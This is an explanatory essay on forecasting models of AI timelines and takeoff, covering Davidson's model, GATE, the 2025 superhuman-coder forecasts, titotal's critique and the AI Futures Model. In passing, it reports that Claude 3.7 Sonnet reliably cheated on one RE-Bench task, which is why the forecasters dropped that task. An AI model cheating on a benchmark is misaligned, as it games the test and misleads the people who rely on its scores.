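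Critics who emphasise bottlenecks argue that millions of AI researchers would soon have nothing to do but wait for training runs and new chip factories. The model includes such bottlenecks. In it, unlimited AGIs with no additional machines or equipment would raise world output only about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold, although Davidson calls these limits a wild guess. Astral Codex Ten found that preventing the explosion by changing one of the relevant parameters required values that seemed out of line with ordinary economic evidence, but noted that this evidence may not apply to a hundred million disembodied workers. This only partly answers the critics. Past data on substitution between workers and machines are weak evidence of how much AI labour can replace experiment compute, and the returns to software research are also uncertain.

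### GATE, the successor

Epoch AI's researchers coded Davidson's model, and in 2025 the organisation released its own, called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). *GATE* (2025) describes an integrated assessment model, meaning one that links the technical development of AI to the whole economy. In its central loop, investment buys compute, compute trains and runs more capable AI, the AI automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

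The main change from Davidson's model to GATE is that investment decisions are made within the model. Davidson described his investment assumptions as "hacky", because spending jumps to a new growth path when AI passes a threshold and nobody in his model decides how much to invest. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, counts the change among its contributions. He also explains that GATE lets an economy accumulate "digital workers" much as it accumulates machines, although complementary tasks, adjustment costs and physical limits restrain the resulting growth.

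According to the AI Futures Project, GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings. Its economic predictions are harder to believe. Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast by economists, highlighted a default scenario in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, compared with about 3% a year recently. GATE seems to describe the feedback loop correctly but get its timing badly wrong.

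Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* acknowledges that GATE has over forty parameters and that some of its optional features can make it unstable. The model also gives little information about what happens after full automation. In GATE, training compute is valuable mainly because it automates more tasks, so spending on training falls to zero once there are no tasks left to automate.

Like Davidson's model, GATE ties the automated share of work to effective compute, so it leaves out insights that compute cannot replace. The AI Futures Model, which reuses parts of this framework, bases its requirement for full coding automation on METR's time horizons instead of comparisons with the human brain.

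### What the model needs before it can handle a missing insight

Davidson assumes that developers reach AGI within the current paradigm, but he defines that paradigm somewhat broadly. He imagines giving experts in 2020 an enormous amount of compute and two to five years to experiment with it before they design the training run. Ideas they would have found in that time count as part of the current paradigm, so a missing insight is one they would not have found, however much compute they had.

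Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a sudden breakthrough around human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Astral Codex Ten describes his response to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects AI to arrive abruptly. The group's best-known argument is that chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, yet only humans built rockets. One reply is that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for engineering. A stronger version of the argument imagines that evolution had been selecting for speed, and that humans, who are slow runners, had then invented cars. Davidson accepts that such a case would be two or three times as likely if sudden breakthroughs happen in AI than if they don't, but he gives it limited weight because it is a single imagined case and evolution differs from a research programme.

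He also suggests treating the argument as evidence for a very narrow FLOP gap. Astral Codex Ten objects that a new paradigm might need less compute, and that someone could discover it at any level of compute, even today's. The objection is right, because a narrow gap means that a little more compute takes AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, but if an insight is missing, no amount of compute does. Raising the compute requirement for AGI doesn't represent the missing insight either, because the interpolation then makes early automation arrive sooner.

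To use the model when an insight is missing, a forecaster has to add a ceiling on the share of research that AI can do without that insight. The forecaster also has to estimate how many years finding the insight would take at the human pace of research, and how much compute and development the new kind of AI will need afterwards. The model can still help estimate how much labour uplift comes from automating tasks.

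Suppose AI reaches its ceiling after three years and the insight is again a median of 10.4 years away at the human pace of research. If software progress is still proportional to labour to the power 0.4, the median waits are as follows.

| Ceiling on automated research tasks | Lowest uplift | Highest uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.8 years | 8.7 years |
| 50% | 8.6 years | 6.2 years |
| 75% | 7.2 years | 4.4 years |

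The figures assume that the uplift works as if every researcher were faster, which is a generous assumption for many AI copies working in parallel. Even so, an AI that can do half of all research tasks may save less than two years or more than four, depending on the uplift. Raising the ceiling from half to three-quarters saves another 1.4 to 1.8 years, while going from the lowest uplift to the highest saves at least 2.4 more at either ceiling. Once an AI can do half the research, knowing how strongly the remaining tasks hold it back would therefore help more than knowing whether it will soon do three-quarters.

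## How did the 2025 superhuman-coder forecasts work, and what was wrong with them?

Davidson's model starts from a guess about how much compute it would take to train AGI. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic started instead from measurements of what AI could already do on coding tasks, and estimated how much more progress a superhuman coder (SC) would require. Their forecast covers only the first stage. Kokotajlo and Lifland published a companion forecast of what would follow, which is the simplest version of the two-stage calculation.

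To meet the superhuman coder (SC) standard, a company with 200 research engineers would have to be able to run 6,000 agents, or 30 per engineer, on 5% of its compute. Each agent would work 30 times as fast as the best engineer, doing six weeks of that engineer's work in one working day. The agents have to cover every researcher's area of expertise. Lifland and Jurkovic also expected the first SC to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a frontier company, although the definition doesn't require it.

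### Method one: extending the time-horizon trend

The first method starts from the 15-minute time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 80% success, and extends the trend until it reaches the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. The two forecasters' median estimates of that requirement were 1.5 months of human work for Jurkovic and 10 years for Lifland, whose 80% interval ran from 1 month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work tasks, but he raised the figure because METR's tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback, and because the people whose times METR recorded were often neither top experts nor familiar with the code.

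Both used a median doubling time of 4.5 months for the horizon. METR had found a doubling time of about 7 months over 2019 to 2025 and about 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, but the 3.5-month estimate came from only a few models.

They also had to choose the shape of the curve. On an exponential curve, every doubling takes equally long. On the superexponential curve in this forecast, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The idea is that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Lifland gave each shape a 45% probability, and Jurkovic gave 50% to the exponential and 40% to the superexponential. Both gave 10% to a trend that slows down.

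If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take n × T months on the exponential curve. On the superexponential curve they take

T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

A work-year has 2,000 hours, so getting from 15 minutes to Lifland's 10 years takes about 16 doublings, and getting to Jurkovic's 1.5 months takes about 10.

| Required horizon | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
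| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |

Lifland's required time horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This adds more than two years to the wait on the exponential curve but less than eight months on the superexponential one. The choice of curve therefore affects the forecast date more than the forecasters' visible disagreement about the required horizon.

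These estimates cover the time until an AI can work at about human cost and speed. The forecast adds a median of four months for making it cheap and fast enough to count as a superhuman coder, and subtracts a little over one month because companies have better models internally than the ones METR tests. It then shortens the total to account for AI's help with research.

### Method two: a benchmark and a list of gaps

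Lifland put much more weight on the second method. It starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research-engineering tasks, such as making training code run faster. People had up to eight hours for each task. The forecasters used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because models could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

The forecasters defined saturating RE-Bench as scoring 1.5, which they took to be about the level of the best human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6. An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still be well short of a superhuman coder, because the benchmark's tasks are short and self-contained, and the AI can check its progress with a scoring function. The forecasters turned the missing abilities into a series of milestones, each strictly harder than the last, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate separated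 each one from the next.

| Gap after RE-Bench saturation | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specific work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
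| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The median of the total is somewhat higher than this sum in each case, because every estimate has a long upper tail.

Some of these numbers are based on data, but they also depend on a good deal of judgement. For the feedback gap, Jurkovic found that performance on METR's messier tasks lagged performance on its tidier ones by 15 months for short tasks and 7 months for longer ones, but he settled on 3 months. Lifland admitted that he had repeatedly been surprised by how little real-world effect came from progress on easily checked tasks. He also found a mistake in his reasoning about cost and speed. Correcting it would have given him 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data, instead of his published median of a little under 0.6.

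### What each forecaster concluded

The forecasters ran both methods as simulations, drawing each input from a range. They then adjusted the results for factors that neither method covers, such as geopolitics and the wider economy.

| Median date for SC, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method one | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Method two | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After adjustment | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

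Lifland's adjusted 80% interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, and Jurkovic's from 2026 to 2040.

The *AI 2027* scenario has an SC arriving in March 2027, earlier than any of the adjusted medians. Lifland said on AXRP that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, but that this median had moved later by the time they published. Nearly everyone on the team still saw 2027 as the most likely year, or close to it. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year can fall years before its median. The scenario describes the most likely year, so readers who took it for the team's central estimate got a date that was too early.

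### Speedups before the superhuman coder

Both methods first calculate how many months it would take to reach an SC at the 2024 rate of progress. The simulation then moves forward in small steps of calendar time, and each step covers more progress than the last because AI helps more. AI multiplies the speed of software progress by about 1.1 at the start and, when an SC arrives, by 8.5 on Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 on Jurkovic's. The simulation averages this speedup with 1 to get the overall progress speedup, as in the earlier conversions.

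The forecast needs a rule for how the speedup rises from 1.1 to 8.5. Lifland meant to interpolate the part above 1, reasoning that going from a 10% speedup to 20% is about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. That part grows from 0.1 to 7.5, so halfway through the progress it should be their geometric mean, 0.87, which makes the speedup 1.87. The code instead interpolated the whole multiplier, which makes the halfway speedup 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5.

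The start and end points were right, so the error affected only the middle of the forecast. If a superhuman coder is 60 months of progress away at the 2024 rate, the intended formula gives a wait of about 39 months, and the formula in the code gives about 31. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error shifted the model's median by about nine months.

The path of the speedup matters more here than its endpoint. If the speedup at SC were 4 instead of 8.5, the intended formula would give a wait of about 45 months, so the weaker SC would lengthen the wait by less than the coding error shortened it. The path was based on an intuition about how hard successive speedups are to achieve, and nobody had measured it.

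### The companion takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast for AI 2027 assumes a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and training compute stops growing. It estimates how many years the work between milestones would take at human pace, then divides them by a speedup that rises along the way. The gap between the superintelligent AI researcher in this table and the best human researcher is about twice the gap between a company's best researcher and its median one.

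| Milestone | Software progress speedup | Human-pace years to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | 5 | 4 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The three steps contain 118 years of research at human pace, which the forecast fits into 13 months.

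The step from SC to SAR shows how this works. At a constant speedup of 5, four human-pace years would take 0.8 calendar years. But the speedup rises to 25 along the way, by the same percentage for each human-pace year of work done. If a step needs Y human-pace years and the speedup rises from a to b, the calendar time is

Y × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

With Y = 4, a = 5 and b = 25, this comes to 0.4 years, or just under five months. The simulation gives a median of 0.3 years because it includes a 15% chance that the first SC is already a SAR.

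The 19 years for the next step come from the same relation between effort and progress that Davidson used. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the field would have done ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matched a median company researcher, and that reaching a SAR would take five more. Going from 10 to 15 multiplies total research by 1.5. The next step is twice as large, so it multiplies the total by 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19. If the first step took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years for the next step.

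The evidence for the speedups is thinner. An SC makes the coding in a research project about 100 times as fast, but the experiments still have to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways abundant coding labour could make better use of the same chips, such as catching bugs before a run starts or giving all the compute to the best project for a while. They guessed the size of each gain, multiplied the guesses to get 5.8, and rounded down to 5. The same procedure gave a speedup of 417 for a SAR, which they rejected as too high. Two other methods, based on informal surveys of researchers, gave 26 and 24. They acknowledged that the procedure's failure for a SAR was a reason to suspect that 5 was too high for an SC.

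The simulation also treats the speedups as known exactly, so all the spread in its dates comes from the human-pace years. Its intervals are already wide, but they understate the true uncertainty.

This forecast comes closer than the SC forecast to including a new-paradigm branch. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from SC to SAR would be a scientific problem, not just an engineering one. For example, research might require much more data-efficient learning than coding does, or a way to train AI on work whose quality nobody can check quickly. They guessed that people would need 2 to 15 years to solve such a problem, with a middle value of about 5, because the field had overcome many similar barriers within a decade. With a speedup that rises from 5x to 25x, 5 years of work would take about six months, and 15 years about a year and a half.

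So a missing insight hardly delays anything in this forecast, but the forecast relies on favourable assumptions. It assumes that today's methods have already produced an SC, and Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that most barriers capable of blocking a SAR in 2027 would have blocked the SC too. It also assumes a fivefold speedup from the first day of the search, and that AI gets steadily better at research while the insight is missing. If the missing insight is what limits AI's research ability, the speedup might stay near 5 until someone finds it, and a search that takes 15 years at human pace would then take three.

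### titotal's critique

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal worked through the code and equations of the superhuman-coder forecast and argued that the basic structure of both methods had little justification, whatever their parameters.

Critics mainly objected to the superexponential curve. In the formula for method one, even an infinite number of doublings takes only T/0.1 months, or 45 months for T = 4.5. The time horizon therefore passes any length an SC could need in less than four years, however short it is today. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

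The forecast hardly depended on its main measurement. titotal also found the stated reasons for the curve weak. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, so the true trend must be bending upwards more than the public one. But if the early models were ready long before their release, the real improvement took longer than the release dates suggest, and recent progress has been slower than it looks. Lifland and Jurkovic had also argued that long tasks are easier to add to a model's abilities than short ones. titotal suspected the opposite for language models, which have many more examples of short tasks to learn from.

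Past data also did little to constrain the forecasts, because METR had measured only 11 models. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and could barely tell the fits apart. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves that arguably fit the data gave dates from mid-2026 to 2031, or never, for AI to meet Jurkovic's requirement. METR's own exponential trend gave 2031 for his requirement and 2035 for Lifland's.

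titotal also ran the model's speedup formula backwards in time. For 2022 it gave a software progress speedup of about 0.6, as though AI had been slowing research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster. This was the symptom of the interpolation error, although titotal took it as a sign that the equation was a bad choice and did not know that the code differed from what Lifland had intended.

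In method two, the published explanation showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores that reached saturation in 2026, but the simulation never used it. Each forecaster instead entered a range of saturation dates by hand, from September 2025 to January 2031 in Lifland's case. Readers could reasonably have believed that the result came from benchmark data when it came from judgement. titotal added that the fitted curve meant little because the forecasters had chosen its ceiling, and a fit without that constraint put the ceiling near the scores AI had already reached. This objection is weaker than the others, because RE-Bench's designers had estimated that scores well above that level were possible, which gave forecasters good reason to set a higher ceiling.

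The team had also circulated a graph of the time-horizon trend that did not come from the model. Lifland confirmed this and, after comparing the graph with real simulation runs, agreed it was not representative.

### The reply and the revisions

Lifland had already revised both methods in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson, though the changes became public only in June. The largest change added diminishing returns to software research, using the same relation between total effort and progress as Davidson's model. It moved the median 13 months later in method one and 8 months later in method two.

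Another change let the superexponential curve begin partway through the forecast, with a higher chance of it starting at longer time horizons. Previously, it applied either from the start or not at all. Lifland and Jurkovic report that, with the smaller changes included, Lifland's median moved 18 months later to February 2029 for method one and 15 months later to March 2030 for method two.

titotal thought that most of the objections survived this update. The curve now became superexponential eventually in about 90% of simulations, and the revision added more equations to a model that already had more parameters than the data could support.

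The AI Futures Project replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The group accepted that the interpolation was a bug, that the argument about release dates was wrong, and that it had badly joined the RE-Bench and time-horizon parts of method two. It had paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Fixing the bug moved Lifland's median for method one a further nine months, to November 2029. His probability that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% in the original version to about 30%.

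The group kept the superexponential curve. The *Response to titotal's critique* addresses the forecast's insensitivity to the starting horizon by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the current doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI is, not on the date. If the horizon were 7.5 minutes today, the next doubling would take 5 months instead of 4.5, and every later date would be delayed by 5 months. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, as in the Reddit user's experiment, halving the starting horizon delays a superhuman coder by less than a month.

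This answers the objection as far as the 15-nanosecond experiment goes, but it leaves open whether the curve is the right one. On that question, Lifland's main argument is that an AI far better than people at coding would beat them on tasks of every length, so it would have an infinite time horizon. If some finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

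titotal does not accept that time horizons should become infinite, since that would mean completing tasks that take a person forever. Part of this dispute is about definitions. Lifland measures a task by how long people take over it, so AI only has to be reliably better than people at whatever they can do. Measured by the number of steps in a task, there would always be something too hard. Even with Lifland's definition, an AI's success rate might keep falling on longer tasks and drop below 80%, which he considers less likely but possible.

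The argument also doesn't establish when the faster growth begins, which matters more for the forecast. Lifland's intuition is that the speedup becomes substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months. Getting from 15 minutes to a 40-hour week takes 7.3 of the 10 doublings needed to meet Jurkovic's requirement. Those 7.3 doublings take 33 months on the exponential curve and 24 on the superexponential one. The original model's forecast was therefore almost nine months shorter because of the part of the curve that Lifland's reasoning supports least. He acknowledged that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons, but found no better one that was as simple.

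Fixing the bug also improved the fit to the past. The software progress speedup no longer falls below 1 when the model runs backwards. The superexponential curve comes closer to METR's earlier measurements, although the exponential curve fits them worse. The group attributed the improvement to luck, since it had not run the model backwards before publication.

Some of the disagreement was about whether such a model is worth publishing. titotal wanted it to have strong theory or a good record against data before anyone based life decisions on it, and advised people to choose plans that would still work if the forecast was wrong. AI Futures Project members replied that people cannot avoid assuming something about AI timelines. Someone who spends years and a lot of money on law school, for example, is already assuming that AGI won't make the degree worthless soon. That is a fair defence of making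 an estimate, but it doesn't show that a model with nine or more uncertain parameters gives a better one than METR's straight line. Writing the speedup as explicit equations did at least let outsiders find the error in it.

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April forecast did, largely because it assumes smaller speedups before that point.

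## How does the AI Futures Model separate coding from research taste?

The April 2025 forecast represented AI's help with research as a single number that rose from 1.1 to 8.5. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 calculates that number from two skills. Coding ability affects how quickly a laboratory can turn ideas into running experiments, and research taste affects how much it learns from each one. The two are separate in the model because experiments need chips as well as code. A laboratory with unlimited programmers but no additional chips can speed up further mainly by choosing better experiments.

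The AI Futures Project divides the simulation into three phases, though the same equations apply throughout. The first phase ends with the Automated Coder (AC) and the second with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

### The equations

Both skills depend on effective compute, and S again stands for software efficiency.

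**Coding labour.** The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The model sets the curve's ceiling at 105% so that AI can do every task at some finite level of effective compute. It then combines human and AI work with a formula like Davidson's, but sets ρ to −2 instead of his −0.5, which makes the unautomated tasks a tighter bottleneck. When AI does half of the coding tasks, coding uplift is at most about 2.8, compared with 8 under Davidson's value.

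**Experiment throughput.** This is the rate at which the laboratory gets experiments done:

X = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, and L is roughly the square root of coding labour, because a hundred extra programmers get in each other's way. Here ρ is about −0.155, so compute and coding can partly replace each other. The constant a sets how fast research could go with unlimited coding and today's chips. The 90% interval for that limit runs from 2 to 201 times today's speed, which is extremely wide. Taking the middle of the interval on a logarithmic scale, about 20, gives these figures:

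| Coding labour, relative to today | Experiment throughput, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 30 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 2.1 times |
| 10,000 times | 3.9 times |
| Unlimited | 20 times |

The model gives the median researcher at a laboratory a research taste of 1 and the best in a thousand a taste of 3.7, meaning that the best researcher's experiments are worth 3.7 times as much. The scale is exponential, so each standard deviation of taste multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute. On this scale, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments worth about 45 times as much as the median researcher's, but nobody knows whether the scale holds that far above the human range.

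**Research effort and software efficiency.** Research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, and software efficiency then improves at a rate of

research effort × S^(1 − β),

where β again measures how much harder each further gain becomes. The higher efficiency raises effective compute, which improves AI's coding and taste, and the cycle repeats.

The software progress speedup at any moment is research effort with AI divided by research effort without it. This speedup is the m in the waiting-time formula for a missing insight.

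### Phase one: reaching the Automated Coder

The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an AC would need. It extrapolated the trend of time horizon against effective compute until the horizon was long enough for an AC. Lifland's median estimate of that length was around 125 years of human work.

He put 90% probability on a superexponential trend, up from 45% in the April forecast. In the new model, the orders of magnitude of effective compute needed for each doubling of the horizon are a fixed fraction of those needed for the previous one. Going from half an hour to 125 work-years takes about 19 doublings. If each doubling needs 90% as many orders of magnitude as the last, the total is 8.6 times what the first needed. At 99%, the total is 17.4 times, and on a plain exponential trend it is 19 times.

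There is little evidence to choose between these values. Lifland told AXRP that he first wrote down how hard various jumps seemed, such as going from one-minute to five-minute tasks or from 100-year to 500-year ones, without checking what his answers implied for the curve. He then fitted the curve to those answers, giving some weight to the past trend. His theory also predicts that AI's success rate will start to fall less steeply as tasks get longer, but he said this did not seem to be happening yet.

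The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of curve. Kokotajlo reported that a plain exponential, with his other settings unchanged, delayed AC by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models brought it back to 2030. He leaned towards attributing the recent speedup to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for completing tasks. Companies cannot keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute, so he expected the trend to slow again.

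### Phase two: from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher

The AI Futures Project expects that once AI can do all the coding, the length of the next phase will depend mainly on how much coding automation speeds up research, how good AI's research taste already is, and how fast that taste improves.

An AI's research taste adds little to a laboratory at first and much more as that taste improves. If every researcher with worse taste than the AI adopts its choices and the others keep their own, an AI with the taste of a median researcher raises the laboratory's average taste by only about 12% on the model's scale. An AI at the 90th percentile raises it by about 60%, and one that matches the best researcher in a thousand raises it about 3.4-fold.

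If coding automation has tripled experiment throughput by then, the 3.4-fold gain from taste makes software progress about ten times as fast as it would be with people alone. The companion takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* assumed a 25-fold speedup at the same milestone. The gains from the two skills multiply, but the tenfold figure depends on the limit on coding's contribution, which is uncertain.

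The rate at which AI's research taste improves is probably the weakest estimate in this phase. Lifland said on AXRP that nobody had really studied it, at least publicly. The model's estimate is based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various other measures. Some direct evidence was available by August 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary results from the firm P-Zero Research showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans in research taste. The tests used tasks with checkable answers, so they are a better guide to AI's skill at choosing among incremental experiments than at recognising a new paradigm.

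### Phase three: acceleration through taste alone

After SAR, the main question is whether AI research can keep accelerating without more chips. Additional coding labour helps less and less, so the fastest simulated takeoffs usually depend on what the group calls a taste-only singularity, in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI's research speedup come sooner than the last.

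The condition follows from the equations. Let q be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If compute and coding labour stay fixed, each doubling of software efficiency makes research 2^q times as productive and makes a further proportional gain 2^β times as hard. Progress therefore accelerates if

q > β.

The group describes the result with a number b, the length of each doubling of the research speedup divided by the length of the one before. In terms of the two constants,

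b = 2^(β/q − 1).

With Lifland's median settings, b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and there is no taste-only singularity. The condition for one holds in 38% of his simulations. In the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, b was about 0.7.

If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months with b at 0.7 and 13 years with b at 1.2. The difference is smaller in the full model because compute also grows, and some simulations without a taste-only singularity still reach superintelligence fairly quickly.

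The median case is so close to the threshold that small changes in the inputs matter. In August 2026, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his estimate of the best researchers' advantage from 3.7 to 4. With everything else the same, this lowers b from 1.2 to about 1.06. Kokotajlo's rate of improvement was already 3, which would give about 0.89 and therefore a singularity. Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree about this rate, which nobody has measured well, and whether progress accelerates in the median case depends on it.

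Since the August update, the model also simulates the training run that a laboratory needs before it can use a software improvement. In earlier versions, a better algorithm raised AI's ability at once. AI Futures Project members found that this change makes takeoff somewhat slower.

The model also leaves out factors that would make progress faster, including the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. It ignores the possibility that laboratories with abundant labour will move to research that needs less compute, which would matter if a missing insight could come from theory or small experiments. Partly for these reasons, in December 2025 Lifland put the probability of getting from AC to superintelligence within three years at 60%, above the model's 43%.

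### Why the superhuman-coder date moved by five years

With median inputs, the April 2025 time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027, while the new model predicted one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Smaller effect of AI's help before SC | 2 years |
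| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |

Very little of this shift came from new observations. Slower growth than expected in the 80% time horizon accounts for about 0.6 years of the first row. Most of the rest came from correcting or extending the model, so the original date was much less certain than its inputs made it look. If the comparison instead uses the April model's exponential curve, which gave September 2028, the shift is 3.25 years.

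One of the two corrections in the largest row was to the path of the speedup between the present and SC, because the old formula overestimated the early speedup from AI. Half of that difference came from fixing a coding error found through titotal's critique, and the other half came from deliberately choosing a more cautious path.

The other correction was for diminishing returns, which the original forecast of April 2025 had left out. Suppose that software efficiency would triple every year without AI's help, that research inputs grow steadily, and that AI then makes research permanently twice as productive. The original forecast implied that the laboratory would gain an extra year of progress every year. With β = 0.8, the value implied by Davidson's estimate, the gain instead levels off when the laboratory's software is about 2.4 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, which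 is equal to about nine and a half months of progress.

The last two rows of the table concern inputs. The April forecast treated software progress as depending only on labour, so cheap AI labour could speed it up even if chips were scarce. It also assumed that the leading laboratory's compute and staff would grow faster than the group now expects.

### Kwa's simpler model

In February 2026, METR published an alternative by its researcher Thomas Kwa, who built it in about 15 hours. It has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and it treats research taste as part of the same work as coding. Software efficiency improves at a rate of

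(L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β),

where L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, which is why the model divides their labour by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. The share f rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never gets there.

Kwa made three deliberately conservative assumptions: AI never fully automates research, extra work on automated tasks can't make up for too little work on the others, and the model doesn't use time horizons, so their growth can't bring the forecast date forward. Even so, the median forecast for when AI would do 99% of AI research tasks was 2032.

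A hand calculation gives nearly the same date. The midpoint of Kwa's range for automation in January 2026 is 37.5%. With the middle value for how quickly automation rises, reaching 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. He assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, for a combined 13-fold. At that rate the increase takes 5.7 years, until about autumn 2031, but he assumed slower compute growth after 2029, which pushes the date back.

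If AI does 99% of research tasks, the labour uplift is 100, but software progress speeds up much less. With the middle of the ranges Kwa gave, α is about 0.21, which makes software progress only about 2.6 times as fast. The lowest and highest values of α give 1.6 and 5. Research output still grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most of his simulations, but growth in compute contributes more of this than growth in labour. Much of the compute growth would have happened anyway, so the 2.6 is the better guide to what AI's help adds in stage two of a new-paradigm forecast.

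The separate gain from research taste is the largest difference between the two models for anyone interested in a missing insight. Without that gain, even nearly complete automation gives only a moderate speedup, whereas the AI Futures Model, which includes it, can reach a tenfold speedup by SAR and then go far beyond it. Kwa says that his model is meant to predict when research becomes automated, and that takeoff could be faster if superhuman taste makes research much more efficient.

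He also thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress is deliberately slowed or hits a wall. His definition of a wall includes a lack of architectural breakthroughs, as well as slower growth in compute and staff. His claim therefore excludes much of what a new-paradigm branch is meant to cover.

### The dispute over the time-horizon parameter

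Kwa's main objection to the AI Futures Model was its sensitivity to one number, the fraction by which each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. Changing it could move AC from 2028 to 2049. The 2049 date assumes a plain exponential trend, under which the later doublings need far more effective compute and come in the 2030s and 2040s, when growth in compute and staff has slowed in the model. Kwa argued that time horizons were too poorly defined to determine this number, and that even rough estimates of uplift would give a much narrower range of dates.

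The model's authors doubted this because there was so little evidence about current uplift or its trend that using uplift might only move the uncertainty elsewhere. After talking to Kwa, Lifland agreed that measuring uplift directly could plausibly be the better method by the end of 2026. The authors also thought it implausible that Kwa's model gave such a high probability to 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's forecast.

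Kwa also argued against the latest dates. Suppose AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, when the uplift would be 1.6. If automation follows an S-shaped curve that rises this quickly, it would reach 95% at a time horizon of about 14 years, far below the 125 years the AI Futures Model required. This is a good reason to give less weight to dates in the late 2040s, but it depends on guesses about the uplift at two points a year apart.

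If nobody knows how time horizons relate to automation, a model that uses them should give a wide range of dates. Kwa's objection is a better argument for collecting better data than for trusting a narrow forecast made before those data exist.

### Three ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project conceded that its time-horizon method had "huge" weaknesses and added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue. Each of the three methods estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) needs, and each author combines the estimates using his own weights.

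The group prefers coding uplift because it is easier to say what level would amount to AC. The simple version of the method uses today's uplift, the uplift at AC, and the time it takes for uplift minus 1 to double. An uplift of 1 means no help from AI, so subtracting 1 leaves only the part that AI adds.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today and 20 at AC, with a doubling time of five months. The part that AI adds (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. These estimates put AC in May 2028, counting from August 2026. Changing one number at a time gives the following dates.

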